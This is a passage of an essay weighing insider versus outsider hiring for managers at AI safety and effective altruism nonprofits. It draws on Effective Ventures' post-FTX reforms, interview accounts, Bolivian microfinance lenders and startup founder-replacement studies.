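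Cremer thought the movement's culture made this worse over time. Its members were already very alike. In a 2019 survey, 81% favoured consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their outcomes, compared with 23% in a survey of philosophers. A few central organizations set priorities and gave out money, and people moved between them, sometimes from receiving grants to making them. Members also admired intelligence so much that anyone who questioned a respected leader risked seeming not to understand. They welcomed minor criticism, but people who criticized basic beliefs were worse off for it. Cremer feared that the movement had confused efficiency with effectiveness and would keep making mistakes without correcting them.

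The survey shows that members agreed but not why. A movement based on comparing outcomes will attract consequentialists, and Cremer allowed that they might be right. Cremer also acknowledged that much of the other evidence was personal impression. Some people had privately expressed similar worries but feared losing respect or funding if they spoke publicly. If that fear is common, it supports the argument but also makes it hard to test, because people who agree with the movement and people who are afraid to criticize it both stay silent.

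Cremer wanted the movement to define value alignment and find out how much of it is useful. According to *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, by a group of critics called ConcernedEAs, people in the movement rarely use the term to mean only dedication to doing good, and usually mean that someone accepts a set of philosophical, political and methodological views.

People within AI safety have made similar criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 experts, whose common complaints about the field included insularity, too little independent thought and a history of ignoring policy. The experts were not a representative sample and disagreed about what had gone wrong. One reader thought the complaints came from two camps criticizing each other, since some experts wanted less extreme views and others wanted more independence from the leading AI companies. The two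 camps might therefore disagree about whether a new hire was correcting the field's mistakes or adding to them.

### Friends, funders and weak outside links

Insularity is harder to escape when colleagues are also friends and depend on the same funders. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* describes a year its writer spent in close contact with the effective altruism (EA) movement while working as a journalist at Vox. The journalist found that hiring, funding and social life were so connected that people who didn't want to join the community were also missing from its professional discussions. EA organizations began recruiting the journalist only after the Vox job and some EA events had made the journalist visible to them.

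These ties also make disagreement riskier. A programme manager who criticizes a project may be criticizing a housemate's work, and the housemate may be close to the person who decides on the manager's next grant. Someone with friends and job prospects elsewhere risks less by speaking up. Overlapping ties can also create conflicts of interest, as they did at Effective Ventures, a charity group that housed several central EA organizations.

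AI safety researchers have long talked privately with AI executives and some policymakers, but they have fewer connections with voters, trade unions and the politicians who depend on them. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, according to Transformer. A former Biden administration official told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington regards them as the devil.

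Some EA Forum commenters want outsiders to sanity-check ideas, because insiders aren't representative of the public and can't easily predict how it will react. Outsiders can also bring new contacts. EA Serbia, for instance, hired two part-time marketing and outreach employees from outside the movement and put them through an introductory course in their first month. One of them now spreads EA ideas in professional circles that the group hadn't reached.

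But hiring can't fix isolation that leaders have chosen. For years, many people in AI safety avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build superintelligence. A well-connected head of communications would achieve little at an organization that still avoided publicity, except perhaps by persuading its leaders to stop avoiding it.

### Agreement on the goal and dissent from advisers

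Defenders of like-minded hiring reply that a small field with an unusual goal can't debate everything and still get its work done. An organization whose managers disagree about its direction will make little progress, and its culture will weaken unless somebody works to maintain it. If half the staff of a safety group thought AI was harmless, the group would have to defend its purpose every time it discussed the budget.

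An AI safety organization has good reason to require managers to agree with its goal. It has a weaker reason to require agreement on how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether to work with AI companies or how much publicity to seek. A wrong answer to these questions could defeat the goal, so the organization benefits from having someone who wants to check the answers.

One defender of hiring mission-aligned people cares less, outside community-building jobs, about whether candidates identify with EA than about whether they try to do the most good they can, respect evidence and will depart from convention. They think such people are rare beyond EA and its fringes. They would be much more open to experienced outsiders without these qualities in advisory roles.

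Advisers have some advantages as critics. They don't depend on the chief executive for a salary, and the chief executive can listen to them without giving them control. But they know mostly what the chief executive tells them, and the chief executive can ignore them. A board that can dismiss the chief executive is harder to ignore, though it may meet only a few times a year and rely on the chief executive's reports. Neither advisers nor a board are likely to notice that the same forty people get invited to every workshop. An events manager would notice, but might not think it strange after a few years in the community. Advisers and trustees from the founders' circle might not think it strange either if they heard about it.

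### Whether a junior outsider can dissent

Suppose a safety nonprofit hires a 26-year-old from an events company as an operations associate, partly to get an outside view. To prevent a strategic mistake, the associate would have to hear about the plan before the leaders settled it, recognize the problem, mention it and persuade someone with authority. But the associate probably doesn't attend strategy meetings, and someone with a month in the field would find it hard to tell a mistaken idea from an unfamiliar one.

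A junior employee on probation has a lot to lose by annoying people. By Li and Van den Steen's reasoning, newcomers may even enforce the group's norms to show that they belong. The employee could then make the staff look more united without sharing their beliefs.

Junior outsiders can still disagree usefully about their own work. The associate might point out that visas take longer than the schedule allows, or that the venue's contract leaves the nonprofit liable for cancellations. Such objections can save an event, but they don't address whether it was worth holding. A director who wants the associate's opinion on broader questions should ask privately in the first few weeks, before the associate learns what colleagues expect to hear.

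An experienced outsider who joins as chief operating officer takes part in strategy meetings and can disagree at less personal risk, because they have a reputation elsewhere and can find another job. The insularity argument therefore mainly supports hiring outsiders for senior posts. The mission-drift argument is also strongest for these posts, because someone with enough influence to correct a bad strategy could also change a good one. An employer can reduce this risk by testing candidates' commitment to the goal thoroughly, while accepting more disagreement about forecasts and tactics. For example, the best head of programmes for the director with $200,000 to spend may be someone who shares the director's goal but disagrees with the choice of workshops.

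## How hires have worked out at Effective Ventures and AI safety organizations

Few nonprofits publish accounts of how their managers performed. The fullest is about Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that served as the legal home of many well-known EA projects. Zachary Robinson, who became interim chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, published it in October 2024. The UK's charity regulator had released the results of its inquiry into the British charity that May.

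EV's purpose was broader than AI safety, but its projects included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its boards had long favoured people who knew the EA movement. It also grew quickly while relying on a newly rich donor, as some safety nonprofits may soon do.

### Effective Ventures before FTX collapsed

EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. It later became a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lets other projects operate under its legal status and share its finance, legal and administrative staff. By November 2022 it housed about a dozen projects with combined budgets of more than $100 million.

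Its management was still that of a much smaller organization. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees made decisions that executives usually make. They gave EV more time than most trustees give a charity, but they oversaw so many projects that each got too little supervision. In mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had started in July and covered every project that operated in the UK. She had no full-time counterpart in the United States.

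In 2022, some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised but not yet paid. Suppose a project has $1 million in the bank, expects $2 million from FTX and spends $1.5 million. Until FTX pays, the extra $500,000 comes out of EV's unassigned general funds. EV had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money. When FTX went bankrupt in November, EV lost millions of dollars it had expected and also faced claims for the grants it had already received.

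The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) describes similar weaknesses at the British charity. As its income grew, the charity didn't follow its financial policies or review them regularly, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another advised FTX's philanthropic fund without pay, so it was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. Until October 2022, new trustees didn't have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The inquiry found no evidence that any conflict had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

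An experienced finance director would probably have stopped projects from spending money that FTX had promised but not yet paid, because checking that a grant has arrived is routine work. The director would have been much less likely to discover FTX's fraud. A law firm that EV hired to investigate found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about it. EV later began running background checks on everyone who gave more than $50,000, but Robinson doubts that these would have exposed FTX. He thinks that would have required at least an expert audit of the company's finances. The British charity eventually returned about $4.2 million to settle the claims against it.

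Factors other than inexperience also contributed. One lawyer could not have served so many projects well, however experienced she was. The boards knew about some of the problems before the collapse and had begun to discuss reforms, but had carried out few of them. They lacked a manager with enough time and authority to fix the problems.

### What changed at Effective Ventures

The boards appointed two insiders as interim chief executives. Howie Lempel took over the British charity in November 2022. He had led Open Philanthropy's first work on global catastrophic risks in 2014 and had been chief executive of 80,000 Hours. The other appointee, Robinson, had joined Open Philanthropy as a research fellow, according to *New Staff in Communications, Grants, Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2020).

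EV wanted full-time leaders who could decide faster than a committee and would feel more directly responsible for the results. Robinson estimates that the change reduced the main decision-makers from seven to two. He also thinks it helped that the new leaders had no emotional ties to how EV had worked. They were new to managing EV but already belonged to the movement, so an organization can get some of the benefit of a fresh perspective by hiring an insider from elsewhere in the movement.

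EV also hired more experienced people to lead its finance team and built a full-time legal team. The American charity changed its auditor and got better advice. New rules required projects to keep enough money in reserve and specified when they could spend. At the time of Robinson's account, almost two years after the collapse, EV was still making improvements its auditors had asked for, such as checking its books against other records more often.

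Every trustee on both boards left. Some were exhausted, some had to stay out of all discussions about FTX, and others disagreed with the movement's leaders. One left after allegations of sexual misconduct. When choosing replacements, EV gave more weight than before to operational experience and less to philosophy and familiarity with EA. It still wanted trustees who knew enough about the movement to judge how a decision would affect other organizations. EV sought references from people who had worked with the candidates, including some the candidates hadn't named, and let project leaders object to finalists. The turnover brought fresh views, but EV lost the trustees who remembered why it had made its earlier decisions.

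There is some outside evidence that the reforms worked. The Charity Commission reported stronger finance and legal teams and more robust policies, and its press release described the charity as being on a surer footing. The head of Giving What We Can during this period credited EV with helping the project set up sound governance when it became independent. The regulator's opinion deserves more weight, because this praise came from a colleague thanking Robinson in public. But the regulator was judging whether the charity protected its money and followed proper procedures, not whether its projects did more good.

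None of this shows how much the new staff's experience mattered. EV hired more people, sought more experienced ones and wrote stricter rules at about the same time, after a crisis had made everyone pay attention to governance. The extra staff might have achieved much of the improvement even with less experience. Robinson also doesn't say whether the new finance leaders came from outside the movement. The case is consistent with having insiders run the organization and specialists handle its finances and legal work, but it can't show that outsiders at the top would have done worse.

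In late 2023 the boards began to close EV and turn its projects into independent organizations. Most project teams wanted to leave, and as long as they stayed, a lawsuit over one project's actions could cost all of them money. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the new managers failed.

### Overcautious advice from outside lawyers

After FTX collapsed, EV's outside lawyers repeatedly and strongly advised against public statements. EV required its staff and trustees to get central approval before commenting publicly on FTX, and relaxed this rule substantially in February 2023. As a result, the people who knew most about the connections between FTX and the EA movement said very little while others tried to understand what had happened. Robinson thinks the policy seriously worsened the movement's understanding of the crisis and contributed to a loss of trust in its leaders.

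When EV's managers pressed the lawyers for their reasons, they often found the advice too broad and kept finding subjects that staff could safely discuss. Robinson thinks the lawyers weren't always trying to give nuanced advice and probably didn't consider the benefits of speaking openly. Some people at EV believe that the first advice they got about legal privilege, the protection that keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, was wrong.

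A lawyer's incentives can explain much of this. Suppose a public statement has a 5% chance of adding $2 million to a settlement, an expected cost of $100,000. If the managers think explaining themselves is worth $150,000 to the organization and the people it works with, they should publish the statement. A lawyer who considers only the legal risk will advise against it, and is unlikely to be blamed for the trust the organization loses by staying silent.

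Inexperience inside EV made this apparent failure of outside experts worse. The trustees and executives had little legal background and no time to evaluate the advice, so they could either follow it or overrule it without knowing the risks. They had also chosen their lawyers in a hurry, and the lawyers' quality varied a lot. Replacing a firm midway would have meant paying another to learn a complicated case. Robinson thinks EV should have spent more time checking the firms before hiring them, much as it would for an important member of staff.

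He also thinks EV should have built a legal team before the crisis. Outside lawyers cost more than employees, and even more at short notice, so EV paid heavily for policies it could have written earlier. He calls this "legal debt". A good in-house lawyer could also have explained to the outside firms what EV needed to say and why, and asked which parts were actually dangerous.

Robinson still doesn't know whether the restrictive policy was a mistake. It may have protected people from lawsuits they didn't deserve, and it seemed sensible to him to follow experts on a subject the managers didn't understand. So fair-minded people could disagree about whether the lawyers helped EV at all.

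### The search for another chief executive

Robinson became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an EV project, and EV looked for someone to replace him at the American charity. Ideally the two organizations would have had different leaders, partly because their interests could conflict. After a long search, EV's executives and trustees couldn't find anyone who matched his combination of operations experience and knowledge of the movement's trade-offs. He stayed on with fewer duties and recused himself from decisions when a conflict between his two jobs required it.

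Some of an EV chief executive's decisions did depend on context. For instance, some projects wanted to speak about FTX, while others would gain nothing from it but would share the legal risk. To choose well, the chief executive had to know how each project worked and how much it depended on the movement's trust.

The failed search fits the claim that few people combine management experience with knowledge of the field, but the job was also unusually unattractive, and an experienced manager with other offers had good reasons to refuse it. EV was closing, so it couldn't offer job security. Its leaders attracted public criticism that they often couldn't answer because the relevant information was confidential. Until EV settled with the FTX estate, candidates couldn't find out exactly what legal trouble they would be taking on.

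Robinson doesn't say how many people applied, how many dropped out or whether EV rejected anyone who was otherwise excellent, so it's impossible to tell how much the requirement for context narrowed the field. The British charity did find a successor to Lempel, Rob Gledhill.

Requiring candidates to already have context also makes conflicts of interest more likely, a trade-off Robinson noticed when choosing trustees. An outsider may need months to learn how the projects fit together, but can vote on nearly all of them without a conflict of interest.

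### Whether outside experts helped

Before he joined EV, Robinson already valued formal training and professional experience more than many people in EA did. He came to believe even more strongly that the movement underrates them, particularly in specialist work such as law and finance.

Someone who knew EV well replied with a different conclusion. Another commenter called him Ben, and he was probably Ben West, who had been interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had also wanted EV to hire more outside experts. To support the case, he made a spreadsheet of every major problem at EV that he knew about and recorded whether having experts from outside EA had helped. To his dismay, insiders had done better in about as many cases as outsiders had.

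Ben concluded that these problems didn't justify giving more weight to experience and less to value alignment. He based this on how well people had performed, which is a different objection from the worry that outsiders cause mission drift. He also warned against mistaking talk about the mission for commitment to it. He thought someone who sincerely tries to do their job well is very valuable, but someone who talks about the mission and does nothing for it is not.

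The result deserves some weight because it contradicted what Ben set out to show. Another commenter did a similar exercise and also got mixed results, with stark examples on both sides. But he and Ben may have counted many of the same incidents, so the second exercise adds less evidence than a study of another organization would.

Neither list is public. A reader asked Ben to publish a version of the spreadsheet or give a few examples, since organizations can hardly avoid hiring and contracting people. Without the spreadsheet, nobody else can check how many problems he counted, whom he classed as an expert or how he decided that someone had helped. If the list has only ten entries, moving two to the other column would change an even split to seven against three. The advice to say nothing about FTX could reasonably go in either column.

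Another commenter asked whether EV had mostly brought in outside experts after something had gone wrong. If insiders' ways of working had caused the problem, an expert hired afterward would have to work with systems built for a different approach. The commenter compared this to American football, where a good player might do badly on a team trained for a different style of play. On this view, the spreadsheet is weak evidence about hiring experts before a crisis.

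That is a strong objection, and the experience with the lawyers fits it. But it matters less to an organization already in trouble. If experts hired during a crisis often disappoint, a board about to hire one should know that, even if hiring the same person two years earlier would have been an excellent idea.

The spreadsheet also leaves out problems that never happened. Suppose a charity would have 20 serious financial problems over several years without an experienced finance director. It hires one, who prevents 12 of them and helps to solve four of the eight that still occur. A list of problems made afterwards would include only those eight, so the director would appear to have helped with half of the problems instead of 16 of the 20.

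Insiders prevent problems too. A programme director who knows the field may quietly turn down a partnership that would have ended badly. But preventing problems is an especially large part of finance and legal work, so a list of disasters probably undervalues specialists in those jobs more than it does other managers.

Robinson replied that his views and Ben's might be compatible. He thought EV and similar organizations undervalued expertise, but he accepted that commitment and general intelligence mattered most in some situations. The hard part, he thought, was recognizing those situations in advance. Even if EV's problems split evenly overall, experts could still have a clear advantage in some jobs and insiders in others. Robinson ranks accounting among the jobs that most need an expert, and research on which causes to fund among those that most need shared values.

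### Operations leaders at Open Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, filled some of its senior operations jobs with people from very different careers. Maura Taylor had been a financial analyst, a hedge fund researcher and the executive director of a long-established social service charity in New Mexico. She joined the operations team in June 2022 and led its business operations and recruiting teams before becoming interim director of internal operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Maura Taylor*.

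Another director of internal operations had been head of human resources at Buffalo Exchange, a clothing retailer, and before that a teacher, political campaigner and executive coach. Open Philanthropy gives only her first name, Anna, but she is probably Anna Weldon, who served on the board of EV's American charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism later chose Weldon as its chief operating officer. Robinson thought her knowledge of EV would be hard to replace. If they are the same person, she went from working in retail to being valued by insiders for her knowledge of EV in little more than two years.

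Open Philanthropy moved Taylor into more senior work after seeing how Taylor performed. Robinson had seen Weldon's work on the EV board before she became his organization's chief operating officer. These later appointments are better signs of success than a first appointment, but they are still modest evidence, because an employer may give someone an interim post mainly to fill a gap, and neither record includes results or the opinions of the people Taylor and Weldon managed.

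Two biographies also don't establish that Open Philanthropy usually did well with outsiders, because staff pages leave out people who struggled and left. One forum user who had talked to staff at Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism found some of them frustrated by how strongly their employers preferred EA candidates for jobs in operations, events and finance. Others defended the preference.

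Announcements of new staff are even less informative, because they come out before anyone can know how an appointment will turn out. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine 2019) introduced Beth Jones as director of operations, and a later announcement named Eric Parrie as managing director for operations. There also seems to be no detailed public account of how operating chiefs have performed at Apollo Research, FAR.AI or the Center for AI Safety.

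### Accounts from AI safety organizations

The 2026 interview study of hiring for operations and management jobs reports how a few hires turned out, without giving names. In the clearest success, an organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The new hire learned enough about the field within weeks and, according to the study, made the organization very significantly more efficient.

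This shows that a complete newcomer can succeed quickly in a senior job. But a job dealing with outside institutions probably suits an outsider unusually well. Someone who has spent years in government may understand officials better than anyone else on the staff, and can ask a colleague about AI when necessary. That experience would be less useful to a newcomer who had to choose research fellows.

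The same study describes a drawback of relying on insiders. At one organization, people without an operations background were running operations and making decisions as researchers would. Their colleagues had to correct the results and give them more training. The study doesn't describe the mistakes, but a researcher writing an expenses policy, for example, might spend two weeks designing an original system when an experienced operations manager would adapt a standard one in an afternoon.

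At other organizations, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty. They learned to manage on the job, with help from outside courses and AI tools, and had less time for research. It is not known whether they eventually became good managers or whether their teams would have preferred someone else.

Experienced newcomers have also had difficulties. One person who was used to measuring success by revenue and product performance found no comparable measures at an organization focused on social impact, and had to help develop them. Another person ran informal training for colleagues on managing people, writing standard procedures and monitoring organizational health. The sessions met a lot of friction, though the person who described them still thought they could be very valuable.

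Such friction can arise even when the advice is sound and the staff are open to change, because a procedure that saves time in a company of 500 may waste it in a team of eight. An outsider has to work out which of their habits will help a small nonprofit, and the staff have to notice when a familiar way of working has become a problem. Both take longer if nobody has planned for them.

The interviewee who had done the most hiring thought that nonprofit experience was the best sign that an operations candidate would do well, better than AI safety or general professional experience. Nonprofits have legal duties, grant cycles and working rhythms that differ from those of companies, so a charity's operations director would already know much of the job. This is consistent with the research on executives who moved between related industries, but it's one person's judgement, and no other interviewee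 named a comparable sign.

A successful hire can also leave very little behind. One interviewee described a six-year-old organization with no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down a chain of former staff to find out. If an excellent operations manager keeps all the procedures in their head, the organization may be almost back where it started when they leave. Employers judging whether a hire worked out should therefore also look at what happens after the person leaves.

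These accounts come from only a few interviews. The organizer of the training programme for generalists, whose experience with newcomers was much worse, described no individual cases. The accounts show that both kinds of hire can go well or badly, but they don't show how often either happens.

### Event managers, part-time staff and contractors

Outsiders have done well in some smaller, more clearly defined jobs. EA Serbia hired two part-time employees from outside the movement, both with relevant charity experience. The person who recruited them reported that their professional skills made a huge difference to the group's outreach. In a comment on that report, someone involved in EAGxUtrecht, an EA conference in the Netherlands, described hiring an "amazing" professional event manager who had never heard of effective altruism.

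In both cases, the newcomers had already done almost exactly the work they were hired to do. An event manager can book a hall and run a schedule without knowing much about the speakers, because someone else can choose them. The two examples therefore support hiring outsiders for logistics and outreach, but we can learn little from them about how an outsider would manage an entire organization.

In a forum thread where operations staff answered questions, one respondent was surprised that organizations had struggled to fill operations jobs around 2018, because recent hiring rounds had attracted many very qualified candidates from outside EA. They thought good pay and advertising beyond the movement had probably helped. The respondent also thought experience in business or other nonprofits was directly relevant to 90% of their own daily work. They would still prefer a candidate who shared the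 organization's values, but didn't consider this very important, especially in junior jobs.

The 90% figure is a personal estimate, and the other 10% could include the most important decisions. For example, someone might spend nearly every day on invoices and contracts, and one day a year deciding whether to move the whole team to another country. The respondent was also describing the quality of candidates, which doesn't show how well hires performed after they started.

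Another participant suggested giving one committed manager plenty of money to hire contractors who needn't care about the mission. The respondent knew of organizations that had tried something similar. It could work for a clearly defined task with a clear result. But somebody has to manage the contractors, and organizations often underestimate how much time it takes to bring in a new person. Hiring someone to help an overworked manager with a vague problem often makes matters worse in the long run.

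A contractor can set up a payroll system from a list of employees, salaries and tax rules, but one asked to "sort out our operations" first has to find out what is wrong, mostly by asking the manager who was too busy to do the work. In another discussion, someone who had seen many such arrangements reported that outsourcing legal advice, staff management, marketing or fundraising often helped a group at first and harmed it later.

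### Why successes become public more often than failures

The post about EA Serbia asked readers who had hired outsiders to describe both good and bad experiences. Only one commenter, the organizer from Utrecht, described a particular hire, and he or she reported a success. Several others warned of drawbacks but gave no examples. Perhaps none of them knew of a failure, but they also had good reasons not to describe one.

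An employer can safely praise a new event manager in public, but describing a failed finance director would embarrass someone many readers could identify, and might lead to a legal dispute or make funders question the employer's judgement. Robinson left sensitive information about staff out of his account of EV for this kind of reason. He could criticize outside law firms without naming them, but he couldn't write as freely about former colleagues. As a result, even his unusually candid account may make contractors look worse, compared with employees, than they were.

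Suppose safety organizations hire 20 outsiders as managers, and ten succeed and ten fail. If employers publicly mention half the successes but only one in ten failures, readers will hear about five successes and one failure. They may conclude that more than 80% of outsiders do well, when the true figure is 50%.

Public accounts also leave out failed insiders, so the missing failures don't automatically favour either kind of hire. But a failed outsider can return to their old profession, where people in AI safety are unlikely to hear of them again. An insider who does badly usually keeps friends in the community, who may learn what happened even if nobody writes about it. Employers may also be keener to write about an outsider who succeeds, because an outsider's success is more surprising. Both tendencies would make outsiders look better than they are.

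Accounts of the whole field, by contrast, can make management look worse than it is. The interviewers in the 2026 study pointed out that people are more likely to write about a shortage of managers than to write that everything is fine. A reader may therefore conclude that safety organizations have serious trouble with management, even though almost every individual manager they read about is described as excellent.

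A large grantmaker could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by asking every organization it funds to register each senior hire, and the person's previous career, in the first week. Eighteen months later, the organization would report whether the person is still there and whether their manager would hire them again. Registering people at the start would stop employers from leaving out those who failed. To protect individuals, the grantmaker could publish only totals for each kind of job. Organizations might still overstate their success when answering a funder, so it would help to ask the staff who worked for these managers as well.

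## Professional managers in startups, charities and social movements

Microfinance lenders, technology startups and campaign groups have faced hiring choices similar to those of AI safety organizations, and researchers have tracked how they fared.

### Two Bolivian lenders

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people ordinary banks ignore, such as market traders with no property to offer as security. In the 1990s, some Bolivian lenders tried to do this commercially, helping the poor while covering their own costs. Nobody yet had experience with this kind of lending. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes radical social workers who had never expected to work in a bank, and bankers who had never expected to hold meetings in a crowded public market.

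*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared two of the pioneers. Banco Solidario, or BancoSol, recruited experienced bankers and social workers and expected them to combine their skills. Caja Los Andes recruited people with little work experience and trained them in its own way of lending.

The former social workers and former bankers at BancoSol arrived with firm ideas about good work. If a trader missed a payment because her child was ill, a former social worker might want to give her another month, while a former banker might worry that other borrowers would then stop paying on time. Both could sincerely believe they were serving the bank's mission, so reminding them of it wouldn't settle the matter. The two groups came into open conflict, and the bank's work suffered. Los Andes avoided a similar split. Its recruits had no earlier profession, and they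 learned to judge a borrower's needs and ability to repay as parts of one job.

Battilana and Dorado conclude that a new kind of organization needs a shared identity that balances its aims, because otherwise its staff form rival groups. They think hiring and training are the most important early ways to create it, but can only partly reduce the tension. Pinz compared 14 nonprofit microfinance organizations in Peru and Bolivia in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (2024), and also stresses the importance of a culture that reconciles an organization's different aims.

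Instead of gradual mission drift, BancoSol had an open fight, which is at least easier to notice.

The two lenders differed in more than their recruits, so comparing them can't establish a general rule. BancoSol also recovered from the serious trouble that mixing two professions caused it for some years. Kurt Koenigsfest became its chief executive in April 2000, and within five years it was the top Latin American bank specializing in services for very small businesses, according to *Banco Solidario S.A.* (Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, 2016). The bank had more than 4,400 employees in March 2026.

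BancoSol's bankers and social workers did the same job. Two programme managers at a safety nonprofit might also do the same job, with one coming from effective altruism and the other from a hospital. A finance director and a head of research have less reason to clash, because neither does the other's work. Los Andes' approach of training beginners also suits an employer with many similar posts and somebody to teach the recruits. A nonprofit that needs one chief operating officer can't train a class of beginners, and may employ nobody who knows the job well enough to teach it. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence for training junior staff than for giving a novice the top operations job.

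### Fit, skills and potential in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed young Silicon Valley technology firms from 1994 to 2001, all with at least ten employees when they entered the study. Researchers asked the founders what they had expected to keep people at the firm, whom they had wanted to hire and how they had planned to control the work. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, sorted the answers from 156 firms into five common models.

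| Founder's model | What keeps staff | Whom the firm hires | What controls the work | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | People who fit in | Colleagues and culture | 11 |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 49 |
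| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills for the task | Direct supervision | 5 |

The other 70 firms didn't match any of the five. Founders who hired for fit considered how well a candidate would connect with the other employees, which is closer to culture fit than to mission alignment.

Of the 154 firms whose survival the researchers could analyse, 28 failed, none of which had started with the commitment model. Commitment firms also went public at more than three times the rate of engineering firms. These results were surprising in an industry that prizes technical talent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* notes that people usually associate the commitment model with large companies in stable industries. After going public, star firms did best. Their market value grew about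 6% a month faster than that of engineering firms, while commitment firms grew no faster than engineering firms.

Only 11 firms had this model, so their perfect survival record could easily be luck. About 18% of all the firms failed. If each commitment firm had faced that same risk, the probability of all 11 surviving would have been about 11% (0.82^11). Luck is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, because commitment firms also had a higher rate of IPOs. The study also excludes firms that failed before reaching ten employees.

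The result also can't be credited to hiring for fit alone, because commitment founders tried to build strong attachment to the firm and relied on colleagues to keep one another's work up to standard. A nonprofit that rejects candidates with unfamiliar manners but treats its staff badly has copied only one part of the model. Burton and O'Reilly found that leaders' values and the firm's actual employment practices were each associated with more IPOs and fewer failures, and that each strengthened the benefit of the other. Burton helped design the Stanford project, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

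### Outside chief executives and the founder's model

Many of the Stanford firms later hired an outsider as chief executive. Others changed their founder's employment model, for example by moving from the informal engineering model to a bureaucracy. Hannan and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes.

| Change since founding | Firms | Failure rate compared with no change | Monthly growth in market value after IPO |
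|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63 | 1 | Baseline |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9, not significant | 1% lower, not significant |
| New employment model only | 33 | 3.3 times | 5% lower |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times | 3% lower |

The researchers write in their abstract that outside chief executives depressed growth in market value, but in their detailed results the effect was significant only when the firm had also changed its employment model. Changing the employment model under the same leadership did at least as much harm. The researchers suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made the original promises break them.

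However, 42 of the 60 firms that appointed an outside chief executive (70%) had changed their model, compared with 33 of the 96 that didn't appoint one (34%). Some outsiders probably brought about the change, while some boards may have wanted it first and looked for an outsider to make it.

Troubled firms may also be more likely to change how they manage people. Some founders and chief executives described switching to tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short (Rigoglioso 2007). Hannan and colleagues allowed for revenue, industry and market conditions, but couldn't rule out that some other problem led to both the change and the failure. The true effect on growth is probably smaller than their estimate of 5% a month, which covers only 42 firms during a stock market boom and crash and would make one firm almost six times as valuable as another after three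 years.

Like these firms, a safety nonprofit grows rapidly and employs people who can easily find other jobs. Its employees don't hold shares, but many care a good deal about how the organization works. A new operations director is unlikely to disrupt that by introducing a budget. But replacing informal trust with timesheets and approval forms is the kind of change that seems to have hurt startups, whether the director is an insider or an outsider.

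### What happens when investors replace founders

The Stanford sample is too small to show whether professional managers help. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies and often sit on their boards, have replaced far more founders. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) examined 11,929 startups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% replaced at least one founder in an executive job, and almost 40% of the replaced founders appear to have stayed in another role.

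Startups that replaced a founder did worse on average. But investors may replace founders because a company is already failing, and a failing company has trouble attracting a good successor. In that case, some of the worse performance would come from problems that existed before the new manager arrived.

To separate cause from selection, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. Fourteen American states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce at different times, and the changes didn't depend on how well any one startup was doing. When stricter enforcement left fewer executives free to join startups, startups replaced fewer founders, and they replaced more when enforcement loosened.

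Suppose a looser law raises the share of startups that replace a founder by 5 percentage points and the share that have an IPO or a good sale by 2 points. If the law affects success only through these replacements, the extra replacements caused the extra successes, and each one raised the chance of success by 2/5, or 40 percentage points, on average.

The *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”* reports one version of the real calculation. In the simple comparison, startups that replaced a founder were 6 percentage points less likely to have an IPO or good sale. The estimate based on the changes in the law was that replacement made success 42 percentage points more likely. The benefit came more from replacing founders in the most senior jobs, and it was larger when the founder then left the company.

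The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Statistical uncertainty alone allows a benefit of about 11 to 73 points, and a version that compares startups with the same investor gives 90. A gain that large is hard to believe in an industry where most companies end up worth nothing. The method also assumes that non-compete law affects startups only by making it easier or harder to replace founders. Looser rules also make it easier to hire engineers and salespeople, which could help a startup even if its founder stays. Ewens and Marx found no clear relationship between the legal changes and the number of IPOs and company sales in each state, but their test was too imprecise to rule one out.

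The result applies most directly to startups that would replace a founder if they could find a suitable successor. It doesn't imply that a board that is happy with a good founder should dismiss them.

The founders were also more experienced than the young leaders of many safety nonprofits. The roughly 1,300 replaced founders whose careers the researchers could trace had an average of almost 16 years of experience before starting the company, and 60% had already held the title of chief executive. If professional managers could improve on these founders, they might improve even more on a 27-year-old director. But investors choose executives to pursue a commercial goal that most managers understand, while a safety nonprofit's goal takes longer to explain.

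A good sale also counts as success in this study, even if the buyer closes the product and absorbs the staff. That may please investors, but a nonprofit that exists to check AI companies' claims would have failed if one of them bought it. The study is good evidence that professional managers can create financial value, but it doesn't show whether they keep an organization to its original purpose.

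### The case against professional managers

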